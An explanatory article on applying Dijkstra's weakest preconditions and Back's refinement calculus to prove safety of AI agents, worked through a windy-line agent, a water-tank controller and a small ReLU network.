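# Predicate transformers as specifications for AI agents: can safety be proved rather than tested?

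## What it means to prove that an agent is safe

A predicate transformer is a function that takes a condition that should hold after an action and returns the condition that must hold before it. Edsger Dijkstra introduced the idea in the 1970s as part of a method for writing programs together with proofs that they work. Ralph-Johan Back built on that method in his 1978 doctoral thesis, where he invented the refinement calculus, according to the standard textbook, *Refinement Calculus* (Back and von Wright, 1997). The calculus treats specifications and programs as the same kind of object, ranks them by what they guarantee, and provides laws for turning a specification into a program step by step. Both methods belong to formal verification, the field that uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets its requirements.

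Researchers have since applied this kind of reasoning to AI agents: neural network controllers, trained policies, language models that call software tools, and AI-written code. An agent here is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them, and its policy is the learned function that chooses the actions. A neural policy consists of many numbers set by training, and nobody can read reasons off them the way a programmer reads source code. Predicate transformers are an obvious thing to try on a neural network because they relate conditions before an action to conditions after it, without describing what happens inside. How well they work is harder to say, and depends on a few concepts that are easiest to see in a toy example.

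### Testing and proving

Suppose an agent moves along an endless line of positions numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Positions 0 to 5 are safe, and the ground gives way from 6 onward. At each step the policy moves the agent by −1, 0 or +1 (a wall stops it from going below 0), and then the wind may add 1.

A careless policy steps back at positions 5 and above and steps forward everywhere else. Without gusts, an agent that starts at 0 walks up to 5 and then moves between 4 and 5 indefinitely. A tester could log a million steps without a failure before one gust at position 4 carries the agent to 6.

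A better tester would add wind, and steady wind makes this policy fail within three steps (0, 2, 4, 6). But a run of 20 steps has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible wind patterns for each starting position, and every further step doubles the count, so the tester has to choose some of them. If the choice is random, the results support a bound on the chance of failure, which is useful but weaker than a guarantee.

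A proof covers every run that a model of the system allows, where the model describes which situations can follow which. The founding text is Tony Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969). Hoare observed that programmers tried a program on particular cases and, once a reasonably wide variety had worked, believed that it would always work. He proposed instead to deduce a program's behaviour from its text, using axioms and rules of inference, as in geometry. He noted that the conclusion holds for the running program only if the compiler and the hardware behave as the axioms assume. People in the field now call such assumptions the trusted base, meaning everything that must be correct for a proof to apply to the real system but that the proof does not itself establish. On the windy line, the trusted base includes the assumption that a gust never moves the agent more than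 one place.

Forty years later, in *Retrospective*, Hoare (2009) wrote that his basic mistake had been to set proof up in opposition to testing, since the two are complementary ways of gathering evidence. He had expected testing to become less and less effective as programs grew, but it had not. His explanation was that tests really test the programmer, because people who keep failing them learn to concentrate or leave the profession. It is not clear how much of that applies to a neural network, which has no professional habits to correct. His account of why industry finally came to care about verification applies better. He credited hackers, who exploit flaws that no reasonable test strategy could ever remove. A sample of good runs is weak evidence that an agent is safe when an adversary is looking for one bad run.

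### States, triples and weakest preconditions

A state is everything the model includes about the agent and its surroundings at one moment. On the windy line, the state is a single number, the position x. A predicate is a condition on states, or equivalently the set of states in which the condition is true, so "x ≤ 5" and {0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5} are the same predicate. One predicate implies another when its set lies inside the other's, and the predicate with the larger set is called the weaker one.

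Hoare's basic unit of reasoning, now known as the Hoare triple, consists of a precondition, a program and a postcondition. In today's notation, {P} S {Q} means that if P is true before S starts and S finishes, Q will be true at the end. Hoare's own example divides x by y through repeated subtraction, and he proves that at the end x equals the remainder plus y times the quotient, with the remainder smaller than y. If y is 0, the loop never ends, but the triple is still true because it only covers runs that finish.

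Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, tightened this by requiring the program to terminate and by asking for the condition that is necessary as well as sufficient. The weakest precondition wp(S, Q) is the largest set of starting states from which S is sure to end in a state satisfying Q. To check that S achieves Q from every state satisfying P, one computes wp(S, Q) and checks whether P implies it. For a fixed S, wp is a function from postconditions to preconditions, hence the name "predicate transformer". Dijkstra held that we know a mechanism well enough once we can work out its weakest precondition for any postcondition. This is encouraging for reasoning about neural networks, because it doesn't require the mechanism to have intelligible parts.

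One computes wp from the shape of the program, working backward from the end. Six rules are enough for most of what follows.

| Command | Weakest precondition for Q |
|---|---|
| Assignment, x := E | Q with E written in place of x |
| Sequence, S then T | wp(S, wp(T, Q)) |
| Conditional, if B then S else T | (B ⇒ wp(S, Q)) and (not B ⇒ wp(T, Q)) |
| Demonic choice between S and T | wp(S, Q) and wp(T, Q) |
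| Angelic choice between S and T | wp(S, Q) or wp(T, Q) |
| Arbitrary assignment to x ("havoc") | Q holds with v in place of x, for every value v of x's type |

The assignment rule works backward from the condition that must hold after the assignment. If x ≤ 5 must hold after x := x + 1, then x + 1 ≤ 5 must hold before it, which means x ≤ 4.

Dijkstra allowed a program to offer several commands, each with a guard (a test that permits the command), and to leave open which one runs when more than one guard is true. His smallest example sets m to the larger of x and y. If x ≥ y, m may become x, and if y ≥ x, m may become y, so either command may run when x and y are equal. Nobody controls the choice, so the result has to be right either way, which is why the rule has "and". Computer scientists call this demonic choice, as if an opponent were choosing. Angelic choice favours reaching the goal,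 so one good option is enough and the rule has "or".

Back and von Wright describe a program as a contract between "our" agent, the angel, and everyone else, the demon. They show that meeting the contract amounts to having a winning strategy in a game between the two. The other parties may not be hostile and may only have their own priorities, but anyone who wants certainty has to plan for the worst. Demonic choice need not be random or free either. They point out that most nondeterminism in computer systems comes from hidden information. A component may follow fixed rules and still seem to choose arbitrarily to an outsider who cannot see its internal state. A neural network looks the same way to us if we choose not to analyse its weights.

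In the windy line example, nobody controls the wind, so the wind is a demonic choice between doing nothing and x := x + 1. For the postcondition x ≤ 5, the rule for demonic choice gives x ≤ 5 and x + 1 ≤ 5, so the agent must be at 4 or lower before the wind acts. By the sequence rule, the weakest precondition of a whole step for x ≤ 5 is the weakest precondition of the policy's move for x ≤ 4. That precondition depends on how we read the policy.

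Under the demonic reading of the policy, all three moves must land at 4 or lower. The worst move is +1, so the answer is x ≤ 3. Under the angelic reading, one such move is enough. The best move is −1, so the answer is x ≤ 5. The policy can also be written out explicitly, for example as "step back from 4 upward, otherwise step forward". The conditional rule then requires x − 1 ≤ 4 when x ≥ 4, and x + 1 ≤ 4 when x < 4. The second condition always holds, and the first holds only when x is 4 or 5, so the answer is again x ≤ 5.

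Arbitrary assignment is demonic choice over every value of a type. If we know only that the policy outputs an integer, no starting position is safe for even one step, since the output could be 1,000. If we know that the output's type is {−1, 0, +1}, the safe starting positions are x ≤ 3, the same as for demonic choice. The difference comes entirely from restricting the type, which ordinary code has to do in a real system.

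### Monotonicity and refinement

Dijkstra listed several properties that every weakest precondition must have. The arguments below rely most on monotonicity, which means that if P implies Q, then wp(S, P) implies wp(S, Q). A weaker demand on the outcome never needs a stronger starting condition. Some functions from predicates to predicates lack this property, such as the one that sends each condition to its negation, and the arguments fail for them. Back and von Wright prove that everything one can build from their basic commands is monotonic. Conversely, they prove that any monotonic transformer one can write down in their logic equals a single angelic choice followed by a single demonic one. The angel picks a set of outcomes it can guarantee, and the demon picks a member of the set. On the windy line, for example, an agent that steps back from 5 picks the set {4, 5}, and the wind decides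 between them.

A command T refines a command S when, for every postcondition Q, wp(S, Q) implies wp(T, Q). This means that T is sure to achieve everything S is sure to achieve from the same state, and perhaps more. For instance, if S sets x to some unspecified value from 0 to 9, then x := 3 refines S, and so does a command that sets x to an unspecified choice of 3 or 7. In general, a refinement takes options away from the demon or gives options to the angel.

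Monotonicity lets us replace one part of a system with a refinement without redoing the proof of the whole. Suppose a policy S runs, followed by the wind W. The guarantee for the pair is wp(S, wp(W, Q)), so replacing S with a refinement T can enlarge the set of good starting states but never shrink it. If we refine a later part of the sequence instead, the inner condition becomes weaker or stays the same. Because the earlier parts are monotonic, the same is then true of the precondition for the whole sequence.

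The written-out policy refines the demonic reading, and the angelic reading refines the written-out policy. Any guarantee proved under the demonic reading therefore holds for every actual policy that outputs −1, 0 or +1, including one nobody has trained yet. A guarantee proved under the angelic reading shows only that a good policy exists, which may not be the one we have.

### Agents that never stop

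All of this concerns a single step, but an agent keeps taking steps. Dijkstra noted in his closing remarks that reaching a state where no command can run is the goal for an ordinary program, because it means termination, but is a deadlock in an operating system. An agent is more like the operating system. Its run has no end, so a Hoare triple about the whole run would be vacuously true, as with the division by zero.

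What one wants instead is a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens. The defining feature, as Lamport's *Proving Possibility Properties* puts it, is that any behaviour that violates such a property does so at some specific instant. "Never go past 5" is a safety property. "Eventually deliver the parcel" is not, because after any finite wait the parcel may still arrive. The restriction has a price. A policy that always steps back keeps the agent within bounds forever and never does anything useful. (Standing still, on the other hand, is not safe here. The wind sees to that.)

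A safety property can be proved with an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Lamport (1990), in *win and sin*, sets this out for concurrent programs, where several processes take steps in an order nobody controls. He treats a program as a set of allowed steps, each a pair of states, and an execution as any sequence of states in which each neighbouring pair is an allowed step. To prove that Q holds throughout every execution starting from P, it is enough to find a predicate I such that P implies I, every step that starts in I ends in I, and I implies Q. This reduces a claim about infinitely many infinite runs to a claim about single steps. For the policy that steps back from 4 upward, with {0..5} as the invariant, there are twelve cases to check, since there are six positions, each with and without a gust. From positions 0 to 3 the agent lands somewhere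 between 1 and 5. From 4 it lands on 3 or 4, and from 5 on 4 or 5. The agent stays within {0..5} in all twelve cases, so any run that starts there stays there, whatever its length.

Here we guessed that the safe set itself was an invariant, and it was. When it is not, we want the largest set X inside the safe set such that one step from X is sure to stay in X. In symbols, X must lie inside both Safe and wp(step, X). Monotonicity guarantees that a largest such set exists. To see why, let U be the union of all the sets that qualify. Each qualifying X lies inside U, so by monotonicity wp(step, X) lies inside wp(step, U), and therefore X does too. Since this holds for every X in the union, U itself lies inside wp(step, U). U also lies inside Safe, so it qualifies, and it is the largest qualifying set because it contains all the others. U contains exactly the starting states from which the agent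 can stay safe forever, under whichever reading of the policy we gave to "step".

When there are finitely many safe states, one can compute U by starting with all of them and repeatedly removing every state from which a step might leave the current set, until nothing changes.

If the policy is demonic, meaning it may do anything, no starting position on the windy line is safe. The first pass removes 4 and 5, because a forward step plus a gust takes them to 6 or 7, and leaves {0..3}. The second pass removes 2 and 3, which can now leave the set, and the third removes 0 and 1 for the same reason. Each pass accounts for one more unlucky step, and three such steps take the agent from 0 to 2, then 4, then 6.

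Under an angelic policy, the agent never leaves {0..5}, because it can always step back to cancel the gust. It also stays in {0..5} under the policy that steps back at 4 or above, as the twelve cases showed.

The careless policy, which waits until 5 before stepping back, fails on the first pass, when position 4 drops out and leaves {0, 1, 2, 3, 5}. The second pass leaves {0, 1}, and the third leaves nothing. One line of arithmetic finds the failure that a million calm steps missed, and also shows the position where it starts.

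Angelic choice lacks a property that lets a team check safety rules one at a time. For demonic choices and for written-out policies, wp(S, P and Q) is the same as wp(S, P) and wp(S, Q) together, which Dijkstra lists among the defining properties. Suppose a second rule required x ≥ 5, perhaps to keep something in view of a camera. From position 5, the agent can obey x ≤ 5 by stepping back or x ≥ 5 by standing still, but no single move guarantees both regardless of the wind. Two rules that are each enforceable may therefore not be enforceable together, and a proof that treats them separately will not reveal the conflict.

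Current work still handles "always" this way. Ernst (2026), in *A Weakest Precondition Calculus for Programs and Linear Temporal Specifications*, extends Dijkstra's calculus to properties of infinite runs and defines "always φ" as the weakest condition that amounts to "φ now, and the same condition again at the next step". To prove "always φ" from a starting condition P, it is enough to show that P guarantees φ now and P again at the next step, which is the same invariant argument. This definition corresponds to starting with all the states φ permits and repeatedly removing those that could later violate it. For loops that are meant to finish, Dijkstra instead starts with the states where the loop has already stopped in an acceptable state, then adds those that get there within one round, then two, and so on.

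A valid proof of this kind can still mislead if the model leaves something out. Suppose we add to the windy line the assumption that gusts never come at position 4. The careless policy now passes, with {0..5} as its invariant, and the reasoning contains no mistake. That assumption is explicit, but Lamport's paper describes an unstated one. He used his new predicate transformers to work through the bakery algorithm, his well-known method for ensuring that two processes never enter a critical section of code at once. He found that its correctness depended on an assumption that earlier published proofs had all missed. Those proofs had to represent operations that take time as if they were made of indivisible steps, and in his later note on *win and sin*, Lamport remarks that such modelling makes it easy to introduce tacit assumptions. They would probably be even easier to miss in a model of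 an AI agent's surroundings, which are much harder to describe than an algorithm that fits on half a page.

### Which reading fits a neural policy?

Once training ends and the weights are fixed, a network that returns one action for each input is a policy written out as a very large number of multiplications and additions. In principle, the rules in the table apply to it directly, and one could work backward from "x ≤ 4" through the arithmetic to find where the network's moves are safe. Whether this is practical for a network of useful size depends on how much computation it takes.

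The demonic reading avoids the arithmetic by assuming nothing about the network except the type of its output. Any guarantee obtained this way would still hold if the network were retrained or replaced by a different model. No such guarantee exists for the windy line, but some other systems do have one, typically because another component limits what the network's output can do.

The angelic reading assumes that a policy will take a good option whenever one exists. Training pushes the network towards good choices but doesn't guarantee them, so this reading doesn't describe the network. The angelic calculation is still useful because it shows which moves are acceptable. The agent may make any move at 0 through 3, must not step forward at 4, and must step back at 5. A policy that obeys these restrictions is safe even if it is demonic in every other respect, so the proof doesn't depend on what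 it does at 0 through 3. The refinement calculus writes a choice left open within stated limits as a specification statement, which is a precondition and a postcondition used together as a command. It is then enough to establish that the network obeys the restrictions at 4 and 5, either by proof, by testing, or by adding code that overrides the network when it doesn't.

Someone still has to supply the predicates: the safe set, the limits on the wind and, in most cases, the invariant. The invariant is a mathematical aid, and a bad guess only makes the proof fail. Dijkstra thought that finding one took "invention", unlike the parts of programming that looked like routine calculation. The shrinking procedure above removes the need for invention when the states are few enough to list. But half a century later, Ernst notes, widely used verification tools such as Dafny, Why3 and Viper still rely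 on users to provide the invariants up front.

The safe set is a different problem, because the calculus cannot detect when it is wrong. If the ground gives way at 5 rather than 6, every calculation above is still correct, but the agent falls. Hoare made the same point in 2009, that verification protects only against errors that someone has specified accurately, not against errors in the specification itself. "x ≤ 5" is easy to write for a line with numbered positions, but for an agent that works from camera images or a mailbox, someone must first decide what x should be and how to measure it.

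## How the refinement calculus turns a specification into a program

The agent on the windy line had to obey restrictions at positions 4 and 5 and could do anything elsewhere. The refinement calculus expresses such partly open choices as specification statements and has laws for replacing them one at a time until only executable code remains. Each law comes with a proof obligation, a logical condition to check before using the law. If every obligation holds, the final program meets the original specification, without anyone having to verify it as a whole.

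### Specifications as commands

Back originally wrote an open choice as a single relation between the state before and the state after. Carroll Morgan, who developed his own version of the calculus, used a pair of conditions instead and called the result a specification statement. In his notation, w : [pre, post] is a command that starts in a state satisfying pre, finishes in a state satisfying post, and changes nothing except the variables in the list w, known as the frame. Its weakest precondition is

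wp(w : [pre, post], Q) = pre, and for every value of w, post ⇒ Q.

If x ≥ 0 beforehand, the command x : [x ≥ 0, 1 ≤ x ≤ 3] guarantees x ≤ 5 afterwards. No starting state guarantees x ≤ 2, because the implementer may choose 3 as the final value of x.

When a specification's precondition is false, the program may do anything, including run forever. *Refinement*, by Cavalcanti, Sampaio and Woodcock, gives the example of a command that adds an element to a set and reports "Okay", with the precondition that the element is not already in the set. If it is, the specification leaves the outcome open, so a programmer may refine the command to leave the set unchanged and report "AlreadyMember" in that case.

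The specification [false, true] guarantees nothing, so every program refines it. At the other extreme, [true, false] requires an outcome in which a false condition is true. Researchers call this specification "miracle", and it refines every other specification, but no code can refine it. A chain of valid refinement steps can therefore end in a specification that no code can meet, so a derivation is unfinished until everything in it is code.

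The table gives the laws that the example below uses, in a simplified form where postconditions mention only final values.

| Law | w : [pre, post] may become | Proof obligation |
|---|---|---|
| Weaken the precondition | w : [pre′, post] | pre ⇒ pre′ |
| Strengthen the postcondition | w : [pre, post′] | post′ ⇒ post |
| Assignment | v := E, with v in w | pre ⇒ (post with E in place of v) |
| Sequence | w : [pre, mid] then w : [mid, post] | None at this step |
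| Choice with guards | if G → S or H → T | pre ⇒ (G or H); S achieves post from "pre and G", and T from "pre and H" |
| Loop | while G do S | pre ⇒ I; S preserves I and lowers t whenever I and G hold; (I and not G) ⇒ post |

In the loop law, I is an invariant and t is a quantity that cannot decrease forever, such as a non-negative integer. A refinement may also change fewer variables than the frame allows.

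### A controller for a water tank

Suppose a tank supplies a building, and its level h, in whole litres, must stay between 20 and 80. In each cycle, a controller sets the pump p to 1 (on) or 0 (off). The pump adds 10 litres if it is on, and then the residents draw d litres, where d can be anything from 0 to 8.

Suppose the owner asks for p, h, d : [30 ≤ h ≤ 70, 20 ≤ h ≤ 80]. This covers one cycle but not two, since a cycle may end with h = 25, which fails the precondition for the next. We can repair this by weakening the precondition to 20 ≤ h ≤ 80, which is valid because 30 ≤ h ≤ 70 implies 20 ≤ h ≤ 80. Strengthening the postcondition to 30 ≤ h ≤ 70 would also be valid, but it would leave the controller less freedom. The calculus provides no basis for choosing between the two. We take the weaker precondition and write I for 20 ≤ h ≤ 80, so the specification is now p, h, d : [I, I].

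Next we split the cycle in two with the sequence law. The controller acts, and then the tank responds:

p : [I, M] then h, d : [M, I].

M is an intermediate condition, and someone has to find it. The law permits any M at all, but a bad one makes a later obligation fail. Here we can calculate it by going backward through the tank's response:

- Before h := h − d, the condition is 20 ≤ h − d ≤ 80.
- Before the residents choose d, this must hold for every d from 0 to 8, so 28 ≤ h ≤ 80.
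- Before h := h + 10p, the condition is 28 ≤ h + 10p ≤ 80.

We therefore let M be "p is 0 or 1, and 28 ≤ h + 10p ≤ 80". The weaker condition 20 ≤ h + 10p ≤ 80 would let the residents take the level down to 12. The stronger condition h + 10p = 50 would make the tank's half of the proof easy, but the controller's half would be impossible because a pump that adds 10 litres cannot take the level from 20 to 50.

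Nobody writes the tank's half as code, because the pipes and the residents already exist. The calculation shows that a model of them refines h, d : [M, I], and the trusted base includes the assumption that the real ones behave like the model. The controller's frame excludes h because otherwise h := 50 would be a valid refinement, even though assigning a value to h in a program doesn't move any water.

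What remains is p : [I, M], which the law for choice refines into

if h ≤ 70 → p := 1 or h ≥ 28 → p := 0.

All the obligations hold. Every level satisfies at least one guard. If 20 ≤ h ≤ 70, setting p to 1 puts h + 10p between 30 and 80, as M requires. If 28 ≤ h ≤ 80, setting p to 0 leaves h + 10p between 28 and 80.

The pump must run when h is from 20 to 27 and stay off when h is from 71 to 80, but from 28 to 70 either setting is allowed. A designer can settle this choice with a fixed threshold, such as pumping whenever h is below 50. A trained policy that learns when electricity is cheap would also work, and electricity wouldn't need to appear in the proof.

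The tank also has to reach 20 litres first. For that we need to refine p, h, d : [0 ≤ h ≤ 80, 20 ≤ h ≤ 80], and the natural candidate is a loop that runs the pump while h < 20. The invariant is the precondition, 0 ≤ h ≤ 80. Each round raises the level by at least 2 litres, because the pump adds 10 and the residents take at most 8, and the level cannot go above 29. The invariant therefore still holds after each round, and 80 − h falls by at least 2 without going below zero, so the loop terminates. At that point h is at least 20, and the invariant ensures that it is at most 80.

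The obligations also show which assumptions each part needs. If the residents may draw up to 10 litres, the regulating part still works with adjusted guards, but the filling loop may run forever because the residents can take exactly what the pump adds. If they may draw 12, M becomes 32 ≤ h + 10p ≤ 80, and at level 20 neither pump setting satisfies it. The specification p : [I, M] then requires a miracle at that level. Cavalcanti and colleagues recommend returning to an earlier step and making a different design choice when this happens, which here might mean a stronger pump.

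A real controller reads a sensor and has no direct access to h. Data refinement handles this by relating the specification's variables to the program's. In the simplest case, a function computes the specification's variables from the program's, as when a sequence of elements represents a set. A noisy sensor needs a looser relation, for instance that the reading r is within 2 litres of h. The controller may then switch the pump on only if r ≤ 68 and off only if r ≥ 30, so that the choice is right for every level consistent with the reading. The same method works for sensor errors of up to 21 litres. It fails at 22, because a reading of 49 could mean a level of 27, where the pump must run, or 71, where it must not. For a camera image there is usually no such relation, and someone has to supply one before a condition on the level of a tank or the position of a pedestrian can constrain a program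 whose only input is pixels.

### Replacing a part

The derivation worked on the controller and the tank separately and assumed that the results would fit together. A substitution theorem justifies this assumption. Let C[S] be a program that contains S as a part, and let C[T] be the same program with T in place of S. If T refines S, then C[T] refines C[S].

The proof takes each way of building programs in turn. For a sequence, it is the replacement argument from the windy line example. Choices and conditionals combine the weakest preconditions of their parts using "and", "or" and guards that don't depend on the parts, so enlarging the weakest precondition of a part can never shrink that of the whole.

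Replacing the body S of a loop with a refinement T also refines the loop. For a postcondition Q, the weakest precondition of "while B do S" is the smallest set X that satisfies X = F(X), where F(X) is "(B and wp(S, X)) or (not B and Q)". Let G be the same function with T in place of S, and let Y be the smallest set with Y = G(Y). Since T refines S, F(Y) lies inside G(Y), which is Y. By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, a standard result on monotonic functions, X lies inside every set Z for which F(Z) lies inside Z. So X lies inside Y, and the loop with T achieves Q from every state where the loop with S does. A larger program nests these constructs, so repeating the argument outward from S proves the theorem.

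The theorem requires every construct around the part to be monotonic, but some languages have constructs that are not. Cavalcanti and colleagues mention private attributes in object-oriented programs as one example. An improved class need not have the same private attributes as the original, so code that relies on them may break. Any program that inspects how its component works, rather than only using what it does, has the same problem.

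Back and von Wright prove that when two commands each just apply a function to the state, one refines the other only if the functions are equal. Switching the pump on below 40 does not refine switching it on below 50, even though both refine p : [I, M], because they do different things at level 45. A trained network with fixed weights is such a function, so if retraining changes its output in any way that affects the state, the new network does not refine the old one, even if it is better. Engineers can swap the two safely only by proving that both refine a common specification that leaves some choice open.

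Sometimes a replacement is valid only in one place in a program. If the tank started empty, the level at the end of filling is between 20 and 29, so the first decision of the regulating phase could be p := 1. On its own, p := 1 does not refine p : [I, M], because it would overfill the tank from a level of 75. Back and von Wright therefore carry known facts forward through the program as assertions and refine the part together with the assertion in front of it. The replacement then depends on the filling phase, so anyone who changes that phase has to check the replacement again.

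### Contracts and games

Back and von Wright treat programs as contracts, which also determines who is at fault when a condition fails. They distinguish assertions, which an agent must satisfy to avoid breaching the contract, from assumptions, which release the agent from the contract if they are false. The same condition can be both. When a client calls a server, the server's precondition is an assertion for the client and an assumption for the server.

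The controller assumes that the 8-litre limit holds. If the residents draw 30 litres to fill a paddling pool, the controller is released and has satisfied its contract by Back and von Wright's definition, even though the tank may be nearly empty. Proving that an agent meets its contract therefore doesn't rule out the outcome everyone was worried about, because that outcome can still happen when an assumption is broken.

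Who counts as the angel depends on the program being written. For the controller's designer, the residents are the demon. For the designer of a boiler that draws on the tank, the controller's free choice between 28 and 70 is demonic, because the boiler must work whatever the controller chooses. With more than two parties, Back and von Wright put our agent and its allies on one side and everyone else on the other.

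They define a play as a series of moves, and a strategy as a rule that gives the angel's move in each position where it has to move. At level 25, for example, the angel loses if it leaves the pump off and the residents draw 6 litres or more, but wins whatever they do if it switches the pump on. The set wp(S, Q) contains exactly the states from which the angel has a winning strategy for reaching Q through S. To win S followed by T, the angel first plays S to reach the intermediate condition wp(T, Q), then switches to a strategy for T that suits the position it has reached. M is the set of positions from which the controller's side can guarantee a win, provided that the residents keep to their limit.

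The game also includes the intermediate states, which the weakest precondition discards. Suppose the residents draw water before the pump delivers. From level 20, with the pump on, the level may drop to 12 before recovering to 22. The tank's response has the same weakest precondition in either order, so each version refines the other, even though the level can dip below the mark only when the residents draw first. If the dip matters, the model of the tank needs an assertion between the two events. The cycle is then safe only from level 28 upward, and the whole derivation has to be redone.

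### Runs that never end

The regulating phase is supposed to repeat forever, but Back and von Wright count failure to terminate as a breach of contract by our agent. An endless loop around the tank cycle therefore has the weakest precondition "false" for every postcondition, so the original calculus rates a controller that keeps the level between its marks no better than one that drains the tank. The invariant method avoids this problem by looking at one cycle at a time, which is enough for safety properties. It does not by itself cover requirements such as "the level eventually reaches 50", and Back and von Wright deliberately left the refinement of continually running systems out of their book.

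*The Refinement Calculus of Reactive Systems* (Preoteasa, Dragomir and Tripakis, 2018) replaces states with traces, which are infinite sequences of values. A component receives an input trace and produces an output trace. Its property transformer, a weakest precondition for an entire infinite run, takes a set of acceptable output traces and returns the input traces that are guaranteed to lead to one of them.

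For the tank, the input is the sequence of draws and the output is the sequence of levels. If the controller switches the pump on below 50 and the tank starts at 50, then every sequence of draws between 0 and 8 litres keeps the level within the marks forever. The transformer's result also includes sequences with larger draws when they are harmless, such as a single draw of 20 litres when the level is 60. A fixed limit on each draw cannot express this condition, because whether a draw is acceptable depends on what came before it.

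Requirements on traces can include both safety and progress. Preoteasa and colleagues specify an oven that starts at 20 degrees, heats until it reaches 180, and then stays between 180 and 220. A single condition on an infinite run covers both phases, which correspond to the tank's filling and regulating phases.

The definition of refinement hardly changes. Component T refines S if, for every set of output traces, T guarantees an output in that set for every input for which S does. Refinement is provably preserved when components run one after another, side by side, or in a feedback loop. The theory has been formalised in Isabelle, a program that checks proofs.

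Feedback is the important case for agents because an agent's actions change what it observes next. It is also the hard one to define because the loop's output is part of its own input. The method is to unroll the loop n times, keep only the part of the output that n rounds determine, and combine the results for all n. In one example, the output of an adder is fed back into it with a delay of one step, and the calculation correctly produces the running total of all earlier inputs. The delay is essential because this version of the theory excludes loops in which a value depends on itself within the same step. The tank satisfies this restriction as long as the controller acts on the level left by the previous cycle.

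Components may also work only for some inputs, so we can calculate which inputs a combined system needs. Suppose one component takes the square root of x and requires x ≥ 0, while another takes an input u and supplies some unspecified x that is at least u + 1. Since x could be as small as u + 1, the pair is guaranteed to work exactly when u ≥ −1. Preoteasa and colleagues derive this condition from the composition itself, without a separate specification for the pair. They compare the result to type checking, except that the types describe behaviour as well as kinds of data.

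### What refinement can destroy

Refinement preserves every guarantee that a weakest precondition can express, which in the original calculus means guarantees about the state in which a command finishes. Cavalcanti and colleagues give an equivalent definition: T refines S if a demonic choice between S and T is the same as S alone. Where the specification applies, T therefore adds no outcome that S did not allow. If every cycle is guaranteed to leave the tank between its marks, a refined cycle is too, so an invariant checked at the end of each cycle still holds. Refinement could still introduce an overflow in the middle of a cycle, because the weakest precondition covers only the final state. Preserving a safety property at every moment requires refinement between traces that record every relevant level.

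Removing outcomes can also do damage. Suppose an agent holds a secret bit k and must send a message bit m, which the specification m : [true, true] allows to be either 0 or 1. The assignment law permits m := k, since the only obligation is that true implies true. The agent then broadcasts the secret, even though the derivation contains no error. The frame does not prevent this, because it restricts which variables the agent may change but not which ones it may read.

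Under the original specification, someone who sees m = 0 learns nothing about k, because m could have been 0 whatever k was. After the refinement, m = 0 occurs only when k = 0. Every remaining run was allowed before, but the refinement has removed the runs where m = 0 and k is not 0. Secrecy depends on those runs being possible, and a postcondition describes only the final state of one run at a time. For the same reason, a postcondition cannot require that an outcome remain possible. For example, a specification that lets a program recommend any of ten doctors can be refined into a program that always recommends the same one.

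One published response is to forbid the open choice. In *Non-interference through Determinism* (1994), Roscoe, Woodcock and Wulf define a system as secure if what an outsider sees is fully determined by the outsider's own interaction with it. Refinement then has no choice left to remove from the outsider's view, so it preserves secrecy. But the designer must decide at the start everything the outsider will be able to see, and much of the reason for using refinement was to leave such decisions until later.

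Carroll Morgan changes the definition of refinement instead. In *The Shadow Knows* (2006), he tracks the set of values that a hidden variable could still have, given everything an observer has seen, and calls this set the shadow. A refinement must preserve the observer's ignorance as well as the usual guarantees. If m is chosen freely, the shadow of k is {0, 1}. After m := k, the shadow contains a single value, so his calculus rejects this refinement. It still accepts m := 0, which reveals nothing about k.

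Morgan's reply seems better for agents, since designers want to leave agents' outputs unspecified. But it requires someone to list what is secret and what an observer can see, including side channels such as how long the agent takes to answer. A proof in the ordinary calculus that treats an agent's messages as arbitrary puts no limit on what those messages reveal, unless other conditions keep the secret from the agent.

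### Three meanings of "compositional"

People often say that verification needs compositional structure and that neural networks lack it. The tank controller shows that this can mean at least three things.

It can mean that we can calculate a weakest precondition part by part, as we did when we worked backward through the residents' draw and then the pump. It can mean that we can replace a part and keep the guarantees of the whole, which is the substitution theorem. Or it can mean that a person can understand the conditions between the parts. M has this quality too, since it describes a tank with enough water for the next draw but not so much that it overflows.

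The third doesn't follow from the other two. Consider a controller that consists of these steps:

- u := 3h − 40
- v := 2u − 5h
- p := 1 if v < −30, otherwise p := 0

This is equivalent to the threshold at 50, because v works out to h − 80. Working backward from M, the same rules for assignments and conditionals give the condition before the last step: h lies between 18 and 70 if v < −30, and between 28 and 80 otherwise. Before the middle step, the test becomes 2u − 5h < −30. Before the first step it becomes h < 50, and the whole condition then holds for every level from 18 to 80, which covers I. The controller therefore refines p : [I, M], and one may replace any step with a refinement of it, or the whole controller with anything else that refines p : [I, M].

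So a proof doesn't need meaningful intermediate conditions. Back and von Wright write that the sequence rule requires us to "invent" one, but their proof of the rule shows that the weakest precondition of the second part always works, and a machine can in principle calculate it. Meaning still helps people guess a short condition when the calculated one would be too long to handle, and it lets separate teams agree on what each part must do before any part exists. It also lets someone notice that a specification is wrong. A plumber who has never seen a Hoare triple could look at M and object that the residents sometimes draw 12 litres, but wouldn't find the same mistake in 2u − 5h < −30 or in anything calculated from it.

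## The weakest precondition of a neural network

The tank controller that computed u and v before deciding was already close to a neural network. In a feed-forward network, numbers pass through a fixed series of layers and never return to an earlier one. A typical layer takes weighted sums of its inputs, adds constants, and replaces every negative result with zero. The last operation, max(0, z), is called a ReLU (rectified linear unit), and a unit is on when z is positive and off otherwise. Written as code, a unit is an assignment to z followed by "if z > 0 then h := z else h := 0". A network of this kind contains only assignments and conditionals in sequence, which the earlier rules cover.

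### Working backward through the layers

Consider a network with inputs x1 and x2, two hidden units and one output:

- h1 := max(0, x1 − x2)
- h2 := max(0, x2 − x1)
- y := h1 + h2

Suppose the output must satisfy y ≤ 1. This condition becomes h1 + h2 ≤ 1 before the last assignment, and max(0, x1 − x2) + max(0, x2 − x1) ≤ 1 before the hidden layer. The conditional rule splits the latter into one case for each on/off pattern of the hidden units.

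| h1 | h2 | When the pattern occurs | What y ≤ 1 requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | x1 > x2 | x1 − x2 ≤ 1 |
| Off | On | x2 > x1 | x2 − x1 ≤ 1 |
| Off | Off | x1 = x2 | 0 ≤ 1, which is always true |
| On | On | Never | Nothing |

Together the cases give −1 ≤ x1 − x2 ≤ 1. The network computes the distance between its inputs, and its weakest precondition is the set of input pairs whose two values differ by at most 1.

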